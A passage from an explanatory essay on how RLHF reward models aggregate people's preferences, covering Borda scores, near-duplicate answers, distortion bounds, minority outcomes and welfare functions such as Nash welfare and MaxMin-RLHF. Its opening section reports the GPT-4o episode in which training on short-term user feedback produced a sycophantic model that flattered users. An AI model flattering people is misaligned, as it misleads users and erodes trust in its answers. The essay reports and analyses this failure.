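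The problem seems to lie more in what the ratings measured than in a few heavy raters. OpenAI published no figures on how unevenly people gave feedback, and the tests before launch also looked at side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the terms used above, OpenAI had elicited people's immediate reactions and treated them as evidence of what was good for them, a mistake that perfectly equal participation would not have fixed.

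The evidence on causes is limited. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't report whether the flattering version changed what people wanted, though an assistant that agrees with everyone might well have that effect.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and would hold back a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. Both changes are sensible responses to what happened, though they also give the company's staff more power to decide that users' ratings don't reflect what users really want. The testers' doubts were justified in April 2025, but a company could use the same power to overrule users who simply disagree with it.

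## Checking what pooled feedback training already does

Even if a developer asks the right people and they answer honestly about what they want, training one reward model on all their answers combines those answers by a particular rule, whether or not anyone at the company chose it.

### From comparisons to a policy

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a question and two candidate answers, usually from a language model, and picks the better one. The reward model then learns from the question, the answers and the choice, but not from which annotator made the choice.

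The developer then assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which is the same as minimising the sum of

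ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner)))

over all the comparisons. In practice a neural network computes the scores from the text, so the reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to maximise

(average reward of its answers) − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the original. It is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the answers the new policy gives, so it is zero if nothing has changed. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, as with the choice between *tu* and *vous*. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that it is equivalent to RLHF in the setting it studies.

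### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose each of the 100 people compares every pair of the three answers about basic income and always picks the one she likes better. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and C beats B by 60 to 40.

No set of scores reproduces all three results. To beat C 60% of the time, A needs a lead of about 0.41, and C needs the same lead over B. A would then lead B by 0.81, which predicts that A beats B 69% of the time instead of 60%. The best compromise gives A a score of 0.27, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.27. It gets the individual contests slightly wrong, but it gets each answer's average win rate exactly right:

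| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These averages are Borda scores. In the Borda count, an answer gets one point from each voter for every answer that voter ranks below it, and its Borda score is its total points divided by the number of contests. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores if it can assign any score to each response. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

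The proof is short. Let P(x beats y) be the share of people who prefer x to y. If r(x) rises slightly, the loss on this pair changes at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x beats y), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best scores, these differences must add up to zero over all of x's opponents, since otherwise a small change in r(x) would improve the fit. So for every response x,

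average over z of σ(r(x) − r(z)) = average over z of P(x beats z).

The right-hand side is x's Borda score. (It also counts each response as its own opponent, with a win rate of one half, but this doesn't affect the order.) The left-hand side is f(r(x)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Because f is the same for every response and always rises with t, a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

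The reward model therefore ranks A first, although C has a total utility of 70 and A has 60. If the original model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 93% of the time. A smaller β brings this closer to 100%.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. This is often true with many candidates, but here C, the compromise, loses. All 100 people ranked C a close second, but its score doesn't reflect how close it was.

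Some developers replace the individual judgments of each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the resulting ranking matches that of another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Copeland's rule gives the same order here, since A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none.

The Borda count also rewards some kinds of dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 40 people who like B best all claim to like C best, C beats B by 100 to 0 and C's score rises to 0.7. C then wins, and each of the 40 gets 0.7 instead of 0. The other 60 can reverse the result by claiming to like C least.

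### Near-duplicate answers change the scores

A Borda score depends on which other answers are available for comparison. Suppose that 15 of the 40 people who dislike A now rank C above B. A still leads, with a score of 0.6 against 0.575 for C. The developer then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds exactly as good as the original:

| | Score among A, B and C | Score after adding B′ |
|---|---|---|
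| Answer A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Answer C | 0.575 | 0.633 |
| Answer B | 0.325 | 0.383 |

C beats the last-place answer, B, 75% of the time, so adding a copy of B raises C's average win rate above A's, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

In voting theory, such copies are called clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to near-duplicates. Adding a near-duplicate should leave the existing scores almost unchanged, and it should score almost the same as the original. The paper proves that the standard fit does not guarantee this. The problem arises naturally with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

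A developer can test a reward model for this failure by adding paraphrases of some answers to the data, fitting the model again and checking whether the scores of unrelated answers change. Procaccia and colleagues ran such a test with descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those focused on art ranked highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

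Their remedy gives less weight to answers that are close to others in the data. They represent each answer as a point in space, and its weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In an illustration with three points in a square, one point has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside it reduces its weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395, so the pair together count for about as much as the original did. In the basic income example, giving B and B′ half the usual weight each puts A back in first place.

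Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates, and in the Paris test its average rewards hardly changed. The test covered only one question and used simulated annotators, and they don't claim to know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Some measures might treat two texts that differ only by the word "not" as very similar, although they give opposite advice.

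### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If each response can have its own score, the fit respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers x to y. Anyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every other response. Since x also beats y, it must have the higher Borda score.

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it computes scores from features of the text. Changing the weight of one feature therefore changes many scores at once. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the fitted reward can reverse a preference that everyone shares, both with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a broad family of other convex losses.

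A made-up example shows how this can happen. A reward model uses only an answer's humour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its length in hundreds of words. Eighty people value full humour at 1 and each hundred words at 1. The other 20 dislike both, and value them at −1 and −0.25. All 100 people judge three pairs of answers:

| How the first answer differs from the second | Share who prefer the first |
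|---|---|
| Humour of 1 instead of 0, same length | 80% |
| 1,000 words longer, same humour | 80% |
| 20 words longer, humour lower by 0.1 | 100% |

In the third pair, the 80 gain 0.2 from the extra length and lose 0.1 from the missing humour. The 20 gain 0.1 from having less humour and lose only 0.05 from the length. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons are about 1.09 for humour and 0.145 for each hundred words. The first answer's reward is therefore higher by

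0.2 × 0.145 − 0.1 × 1.09 ≈ −0.08,

so the reward model ranks it below the answer that nobody prefers.

Most of the error comes from the second pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80–20 split corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. If 1,000 words are worth 1.4, then 100 words are worth only 0.14. The people in the example disagree strongly about length, but the fitted weight on length is so small that it implies they barely care about it.

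Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice for each pair must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They also construct a linear rule that never does. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical fitting method and reports fewer violations than with the linear Bradley-Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data.

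These results apply most directly when the features are fixed. Developers often train the features too, but Halpern and colleagues report that other researchers have extended the failure to richer reward models. A developer can test for the failure by setting aside pairs on which all the annotators agreed and checking how the reward model ranks them. The overlapping judgments in the Community Alignment dataset are suitable for this. Ten annotators may all agree even when the population doesn't. If 90% of the population prefers one answer, ten random people will all choose it about 35% of the time. But a reward model that often gets such pairs wrong has a problem even if the preference isn't quite unanimous.

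### What comparisons leave out

In the original example, people would make the same choices if C were worth 0.1 to each of them instead of 0.7. C's total utility would then be 10 instead of 70, and A would be the best answer. No method that uses only these choices can select the best answer in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the missing information matters a lot. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback, and most of the customers come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while some poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

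Inconsistent choices can reveal some of this information, because people tend to be more consistent when they care more. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, a person with utilities u chooses x over y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))). A higher η means more consistent choices. In the 100-person example, with C worth 0.7 again, the Borda scores are:

| | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
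| η = 5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| η = 10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Perfectly consistent choices | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When η is 5, A's supporters choose it over C only 82% of the time, because they gain 0.3 from that choice. The other 40 people choose C over A 97% of the time, because they gain 0.7. C then gets the highest reward, as it should. If annotators are more consistent, A gets the highest reward again.

However, inconsistent choices don't always reveal which answer has the higher total utility. Suppose that η is 10 and that 32 people out of 100 value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0. The other 68 value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The 32 choose X almost every time, and the 68 choose it about 27% of the time, so X wins almost exactly half of all comparisons. This looks like a tie, but X has a total utility of 32 and Y only 6.8. If X and Y were swapped, Y would be better by the same margin and the data would look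 almost identical.

The cause is the shape of σ, which flattens as the gap in utility grows. The 32 can't choose X more than 100% of the time, however much they like it. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled win rates identify the best answer reliably only if the probability of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with the gap in utility. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an estimate of people's average rewards within any fixed margin of error, even with two types of annotator, two answers and unlimited data.

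So a developer can't detect this failure from the pooled comparisons alone. The developer also needs other information from at least some annotators, such as several comparisons from each person or direct evidence of how much they care.

### How much welfare can this lose?

Even if we can't identify the best answer, we can ask how bad the chosen one might be. For a given population, Gölz and colleagues divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population:

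distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained policy).

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. In the basic income example, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 70/60, or about 1.17. The distortion considers every possible population, as long as all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Most of the bounds depend on one expression,

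K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to 1 when people choose almost at random and close to η/2 when they are very consistent. If η is 10, K is about 5.

| Method | Distortion, given unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many possible answers | At least K |
| RLHF with no limit on drift | At most K², and at least about η when η is large |
| RLHF with a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with η |
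| Nash learning from human feedback | At most K, with or without a limit on drift |

Nash learning from human feedback does not give each answer a score. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. Gölz and colleagues derive its guarantee by placing straight lines above and below the curve σ. If U(x) is the average utility of x, the upper line gives

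P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ η × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

Let x be the Nash policy and y the best allowed policy. Since x wins at least half the time against y, the left-hand side is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals K. This argument fails for RLHF because the answer with the highest Borda score can lose a direct comparison with the best answer. The RLHF proof has to use the straight lines twice, which is why its bound is K².

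Limiting how far the policy can drift makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Take a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with η equal to 10 and three answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Z appears in nearly all the comparisons but the original model almost never produces it. If the policy must stay close to the original model, it can't give Z often enough to matter, so the choice is effectively between X and Y. X is better, with an average utility of about 0.1 compared with 0.0002 for Y. But the rewards for X and Y depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z in about 25 of every 100,000 comparisons, because a tiny group loves Y, while X beats Z in about 22. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X, and the trained policy gives people about 1/500 of the utility they could have had.

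This example is contrived, since Z has to appear tens of thousands of times as often as X or Y. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether losses can grow exponentially when the original model supplies the answers for comparison, which is closer to common practice. They prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for a fixed η if the developer instead chooses the pairs to compare badly enough. They see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, which is the reason for their concern.

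The bounds hold even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind isn't enough. They don't measure how much utility any existing assistant loses. They also concern only average utility, so a policy could have a ratio of 1 and still give one group nothing.

### What happens to smaller groups

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) ask how often a minority gets its way when a system averages people's preferences. They examine a proposal that followed the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The proposed method estimates a list of weights for each person, such as how much the victims' ages matter to that person, and then averages the lists. It differs from pooled feedback training because it keeps track of who gave which answers, but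 both end with one scoring formula for everyone.

In the model that Feffer and colleagues use, everyone in the majority has one list of weights and everyone in the minority has another. Each list is an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The car follows the direction of the average arrow. The minority then wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and it does worse as the disagreement grows. For a minority of 40%, their formulas imply:

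| Angle between the groups | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 90° | 37% |
| 120° | 34% |
| 150° | 26% |

These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. If the groups can misreport, the majority can always find a report that moves the average exactly to its own true position. The minority may then change its report too, and the process may not settle. But in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report alone, the majority wins every dispute. With a 40% minority, a stable outcome exists if the angle is below about 138°.

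The result is mathematical, and Feffer and colleagues did not test it on real voters. It assumes two groups with no internal disagreement, people who can report their weights directly, and dilemmas that vary equally in every direction. They argue that the problem would remain if opinions also varied within the groups, but its size could be quite different. Still, the example shows that giving everyone equal weight in an average doesn't give each group a proportionate share of the decisions.

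Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, study reward models more directly, using a simulation. They programmed 60 artificial raters to make 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another preferred detailed ones, and the third preferred technical and formal ones. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the training data, then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each. They measured how often the models predicted the choices of raters they had not trained on:

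| | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooled training lets majority preferences dominate. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because all three groups had 20 members. They call the second group the majority, but something other than its size must explain why the single model predicted its choices better.

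The single model's overall accuracy of 46.9% is also below the 50% expected by chance. A model can't learn much from people who want opposite things, but a result below chance suggests that it also fit the new raters poorly. The change in the gap could be partly luck. The test set held a quarter of the raters, so if the split was even, each group had roughly 80 comparisons and its accuracy had a standard error of five to six points. The researchers also didn't train a policy, so we don't know what answers people would have received.

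The improvement for all three groups is large enough to take more seriously, and it makes sense that separate reward models would better serve raters with opposite tastes. But three reward models are three objectives, which help if the system can identify the kind of user and don't determine which answer to give when everyone must have the same default.

### Does an accuracy gap measure procedure or outcome?

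Gopinadh and colleagues define procedural fairness as preserving distinct preference signals while training the reward model. This definition concerns what happens to people's judgments before they become a score. But the gap they report measures an outcome, how well the finished model predicts each group's choices, and the procedure and the outcome can each be fair without the other.

A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts each group's choices no better than chance, so its gap is zero, although nobody has any influence over it. If a developer instead drew one person at random and adopted her preferences, everyone would have the same chance of deciding, but the gap between her group and the others could be very large. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to how the developer treats people. Two of the simulated groups followed their own taste 85% of the time and the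 third 80%, so even perfect knowledge of their tastes would leave a gap of about five percentage points.

The accuracy gap is still useful for finding people whose preferences a reward model predicts poorly, but it doesn't measure fair chances or legitimacy. A more direct test of equal say would be to change some of one group's answers, retrain the model and measure how far the policy moves, then do the same for the other groups.

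Pooled training passes one simple version of that test. If everybody judges the same pairs, swapping all of one person's judgments with another's doesn't change the reward model. In this sense, each of the 40 people who dislike answer A has the same weight as each of the other 60, but with β at 0.1, the 40 still get A about 93% of the time.

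## Choosing a welfare function on purpose

A developer who records who made each comparison can estimate each person's utilities separately and then decide how to combine them. The usual candidates are the sum, the product and the minimum. If Uᵢ(π) is person i's expected utility under a policy π, the developer looks for the policy with the highest value of one of these:

- Sum: U₁(π) + U₂(π) + … + Uₙ(π)
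- Product: U₁(π) × U₂(π) × … × Uₙ(π)
- Minimum: the smallest of U₁(π), U₂(π), …, Uₙ(π)

The sum is the utilitarian formula. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining leads to it. The minimum follows John Rawls's view that inequality should exist only as far as it helps the worst-off.

### What each formula chooses

In the example of 100 people, the balanced answer C is best under all three formulas. It has the highest total, 70, and the highest minimum, because no lottery gives both camps more than 0.7. It also has the highest product. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A raises the utility of each of the 60 by 0.43% and lowers that of each of the 40 by 1%, so the product falls by about 14%. Moving it to B instead lowers the product by more.

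Without C, if A has probability p, each of the 60 expects p and each of the 40 expects 1 − p.

- The sum is 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p, which is highest when p is 1.
- The product is p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. Its logarithm stops rising where 60/p = 40/(1 − p), so p is 0.6.
- The minimum is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 0.5.

Total utility is 60 under the first policy, 52 under the second and 50 under the third.

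The formulas can also disagree when there is a compromise, if people like it less. Suppose C is worth only 0.55 to everyone:

| | C worth 0.7 | C worth 0.55 | No C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | C | A | A |
| Product | C | C 89%, A 11% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Minimum | C | C | A 50%, B 50% |

As with the concert ticket, the product and the minimum can favour lotteries only because the developer applies them to whole policies. If the developer scored A and B separately, each would get 0 under both formulas, and every lottery between them would tie.

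*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes a family of formulas that includes all three. Each formula adds up Uᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α), where a larger α puts more emphasis on equality. An α of 0 gives the sum, an α of 1 corresponds to the product (the formula becomes a sum of logarithms), and a very large α approaches the minimum. Without C, the odds of A against B are 1.5^(1/α), so A gets 69% of the probability when α is 0.5 and 55% when α is 2.

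It is hard to know which α one believes in. Chen and Hooker suggest that a different formula, developed by Hooker and H. P. Williams, may be easier to interpret. The developer chooses a gap Δ, and anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as equally badly off. Everyone else counts at their own utility minus Δ. With C worth 0.55, answer C scores 55 and answer A scores 60(1 − Δ), leaving out a constant common to both, so C wins if Δ is above about 0.08.

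### Reasons for and against each formula

Apart from Harsanyi's theorem, the best argument for the sum is probably that people face many decisions. Someone in the minority on one question is often in the majority on another, so maximising the sum each time can leave nearly everyone better off in the long run. This doesn't help people who are in the minority on most questions.

A good argument for the product is that no group has reason to break away. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a test from game theory in which any group may take its share of the probability and use it as it likes. If the group could make one member better off this way and none worse off, it has grounds to object. A policy is in the "ex ante core" if no group has grounds to object.

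In the example without C, the 40 can object if the assistant always gives A, because putting 40% of the probability on B would give them 0.4 instead of 0. The 60 can object to an even lottery, because putting 60% on A would give them 0.6 instead of 0.5. Nobody can object to the 60/40 lottery. Maximising the product always produces a policy in the core, a known result that Blair and Larson apply to writing a statement on behalf of a group.

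They represent each person by a language model, and measure her utility from a statement by the probability that her model would write it. In an artificial test with 81 possible statements, no group could improve on the policy that maximised the product, however polarised the simulated people were. Groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on always using the statement with the highest total. This confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show that real participants would accept the result. The probability that someone would write a statement is also a doubtful measure of how much she wants it adopted.

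Maximizing the minimum utility protects small groups the most, but it takes no account of their size. If 99 people wanted A and one wanted B, it would still produce an even lottery, while maximizing the product of utilities would give B a 1% chance. Moving from the product's lottery to the even one would cut total utility from about 98 to 50 to benefit one person.

Chen and Hooker's main example, a bank that allocates loans, shows the differences more practically. They measure an applicant's utility as the size of the loan times the predicted probability that the applicant will repay it. Suppose the bank has 100 to lend, and that one applicant is 90% likely to repay and the other 60%:

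| | Loan to the safer applicant | Loan to the riskier applicant | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 90 and 0 |
| Product | 50 | 50 | 45 and 30 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 | 36 and 36 |

Maximizing the sum puts all the money where it does the most good. When maximizing the product, the repayment probabilities make no difference, because they multiply the product by the same amount for every split. Maximizing the minimum gives the riskier applicant more money to make up for the lower chance of repayment.

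Chen and Hooker tried these formulas on a German dataset of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks. They predicted repayment for 200 of them and divided a fixed fund among them, averaging the results over five random splits of the data. Maximising the sum met a larger share of older applicants' requests than of younger ones', and maximising the product made the shares more equal. The method did this without a list of groups to protect, which is an advantage over fairness measures that require one. However, a different definition of utility could have changed the result.

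### Which compromise do people prefer?

There is some experimental evidence that people find the product's compromises more intuitive than the sum's. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals. Each proposal would affect three groups of equal size, for instance by cutting the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise". Here are two of the proposals from one scenario:

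| | Saving for each group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both charts. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants. In the main set of scenarios, each condition produced 216 responses to cases where the two formulas disagreed:

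| | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal | 67–76% | 54% |
| Chose the sum's proposal | 11–18% | 17% |

Guessing would give 33% for each. The charts seem to have helped people follow the task. When the two formulas agreed, 64–76% of responses matched them if people saw charts, compared with 42% if they did not. The preference for the product also appeared with the area chart and with no chart, so it does not seem to come from the volume chart alone.

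Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred proposals that maximise the product to those that maximise the minimum or a sum with a penalty for inequality. Earlier studies they cite found that people would rather maximise the total than the position of the worst-off. So most people may want something between the sum and the minimum.

The question may have favoured the product, since "best compromise" suggests that each side should get something. The scale matters too. The lowest possible saving was $1, so close to zero that the product almost rules out any proposal that gives a group that amount. If each group's saving were $100 larger, the products would be about 4.08 million for the unequal proposal and 3.44 million for the equal one, so the unequal proposal would have the higher product as well as the higher sum. It would be useful to know whether people's choices would also switch.

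The disagreements can be rare. The two formulas picked different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios from which Moore and colleagues drew the main set. When they applied both formulas to existing datasets, the disagreement rate was 15% for a dataset about values that bear on everyday dilemmas and 0.7% for the Moral Machine survey. They regard these figures as rough. The participants never had to choose between lotteries, so we can't tell from the study whether people would accept a 60/40 draw between A and B.

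### Do the lotteries respect procedure?

At first sight, both lotteries seem fair. In the 60/40 lottery, each of the 100 people adds one percentage point to the probability of her favourite answer, which looks like an equal say. In the 50/50 lottery, everyone has the same chance of getting her favourite, which looks like a fair chance.

But both formulas depend only on expected utilities. Suppose the developer finds an answer D that is worth 0.6 to each of the 60 and 0.4 to each of the 40. Always giving D scores the same as the 60/40 lottery under all three formulas, although nobody then has any chance of getting A or B. If D were slightly better for everyone, it would score higher than the lottery under all three. Under these formulas, the lottery is only a way to spread expected welfare when no single answer does so, and people have no right to it.

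The product does guarantee groups something close to a proportionate say. Whatever other answers the developer adds, at least one of the 40 will expect 0.4 or more, because otherwise they could object that putting their 40% share of the probability on B would make them all better off. A single member has much less protection. If a new answer were worth 1 to everyone except one of the 40, who got 0 from it, the product would choose it about 98% of the time and B the rest, so she would expect less than 0.02. The minimum does not protect even the 60 as a group, since it leads to an even lottery, from which they all expect only 0.5 rather than 0.6. The product guarantees a level of welfare, not influence, so an outsider who guessed everyone's utilities correctly could provide it without asking anyone.

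This may be enough for a developer who thinks fair procedures matter because of how they distribute benefits. Someone who thinks people are owed a real chance, or a part in the decision, needs a further requirement.

### What the developer has to know

The formulas need different information about utility. Suppose the developer doubles all the utilities of the 40 in the example without C, or instead adds 0.2 to them. Neither change affects what anyone would choose, even between gambles, but they can change the policy. The table gives the probability of A:

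| | Original numbers | Doubled for the 40 | 0.2 added for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Product | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Minimum | 50% | 67% | 60% |

To use the sum, a developer must be able to compare the sizes of different people's gains, but the zero points don't matter. The product doesn't require a common unit, but each person's scale needs a meaningful zero, such as how well off she would be without the assistant. To use the minimum, the developer must be able to tell which of two people is worse off, so both the units and the zeros matter.

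The choice of welfare function also affects how people might misreport their preferences. Under the sum, the 40 can win by claiming to care more. Under the minimum, claiming larger utilities hurts them, and they do better by pretending that every answer leaves them badly off. Under the product, rescaling their utilities has no effect, but claiming a lower starting point does affect the result.

The product and the minimum also require the developer to know which gains go to the same people. Suppose half of all users like jokes and the other half dislike them, and the same is true of detailed answers. Each user gets 1 for each feature that matches their preference, and the assistant always gives detailed answers with jokes. If the same people like both, half of all users get 2 and the rest get 0. If the people who like jokes are the ones who dislike detail, everyone gets 1. The average is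 1 in both cases, but the minimum is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases, with half choosing jokes and half choosing detail. Asking each person about both features distinguishes the two cases. When answers are noisy, even repeating a question can help. If everyone is indifferent between two answers and chooses at random, half of them will change their choice the second time, whereas almost nobody will if the population is split into two equal camps with strong opposing preferences.

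According to Halpern and colleagues, two papers prove general versions of this point for utilities that are weighted sums of features. Chidambaram and colleagues studied people who choose noisily. Ge and colleagues, in a different paper from the one on unanimous preferences, studied people who choose consistently. Both found that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two answers ranks higher under a more egalitarian formula. With two comparisons per person, and under mild conditions, the developer can recover the whole distribution of preference types and so maximise any welfare function.

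Asking people to pick the best of three answers can have a similar effect. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much she cares, although a slow choice could just mean a long answer. These theorems show that the mix of types in the population can be recovered in principle, but they don't show how to recover any particular person's utilities. Estimates from a real dataset with two comparisons per person might still be very imprecise.

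### From MaxMin-RLHF to searching for a fair statement

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, an early method that used the minimum in language model training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) places it among methods that work with hidden types of preference and optimise the policy for a particular aim. MaxMin-RLHF aims to do as well as possible for the type that the policy serves worst.

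The result depends on how well the types match the disagreement. If the developer separates the 60 from the 40 and there is no C, maximising the lower of the two groups' averages gives an even lottery. If instead 60% of each group prefers A, both averages are highest when the assistant always gives A, so the method helps the 40 no more than maximising the sum does.

Later work includes personalised models and versions of direct preference optimisation for unknown types. Blair and Larson apply the minimum while the model generates text. To produce a single group statement, they search possible continuations and keep those that score best for the person whose own model assigns the text the lowest probability. They report that this works better for the worst-served person than several alternatives, including the Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements and has people vote on them.

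The product needs a different training procedure from an ordinary reward. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's expected utilities, so a small gain for person i, whose expected utility is Uᵢ, is weighted by 1/Uᵢ. At the 60/40 lottery, the weights are 1/0.6 for each of the 60 people and 1/0.4 for each of the 40. Answer A then scores 60/0.6 = 100 and answer B 40/0.4 = 100. If the developer froze these weights and trained on the weighted sum as an ordinary reward, every lottery between A and B would score the same, so the developer has to keep updating the weights as the policy changes.

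### Welfare floors and the impact vector

A developer who doesn't want to choose between maximising total utility and prioritising the worst-off person could maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first summarises what a model does in a short list of numbers called the impact vector.

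Suppose half of all questions offer a choice between a humorous and a serious answer, and the other half between a detailed and a brief one. A model picks the humorous answer 90% of the time and the detailed one 60% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin on every question, its impact is

- humour: ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2
- detail: ½ × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05

Ann values humour at 1 and detail at −2, so her welfare is 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.1. Bob values humour at −1 and detail at 1, so his is −0.15, and he would be better off if the model chose at random. In general, let α_z be the difference in features between the two answers to question z, θ the model's own weights and θₙ person n's weights. Then

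impact ψ = average over z of α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − ½), and welfare of person n = θₙ · ψ.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Two models with the same impact therefore give each person the same average welfare, even if the models differ internally.

Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters, but it is just a weighted sum of the components of the model's impact. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, in this case a square from −0.25 to 0.25 in each direction. Maximising total welfare over such a shape is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the shape corresponds to a model, and that models can come as close as we like to the impacts on the edge.

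A welfare floor for person n is the condition θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ. This condition is linear in ψ, so the problem remains a linear programme. If wₙ is person n's original weight, the best policy under the floors also maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare with weights wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is zero unless person n's welfare is exactly at her floor, in which case it can be positive.

The example without C shows what this does. Measured against a coin toss, each of the 60 has a welfare of p − ½ and each of the 40 has ½ − p. If everyone has the same floor, the results are:

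| Floor | Probability of A | Average welfare | Weight of each of the 40, relative to the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.10 | 1 |
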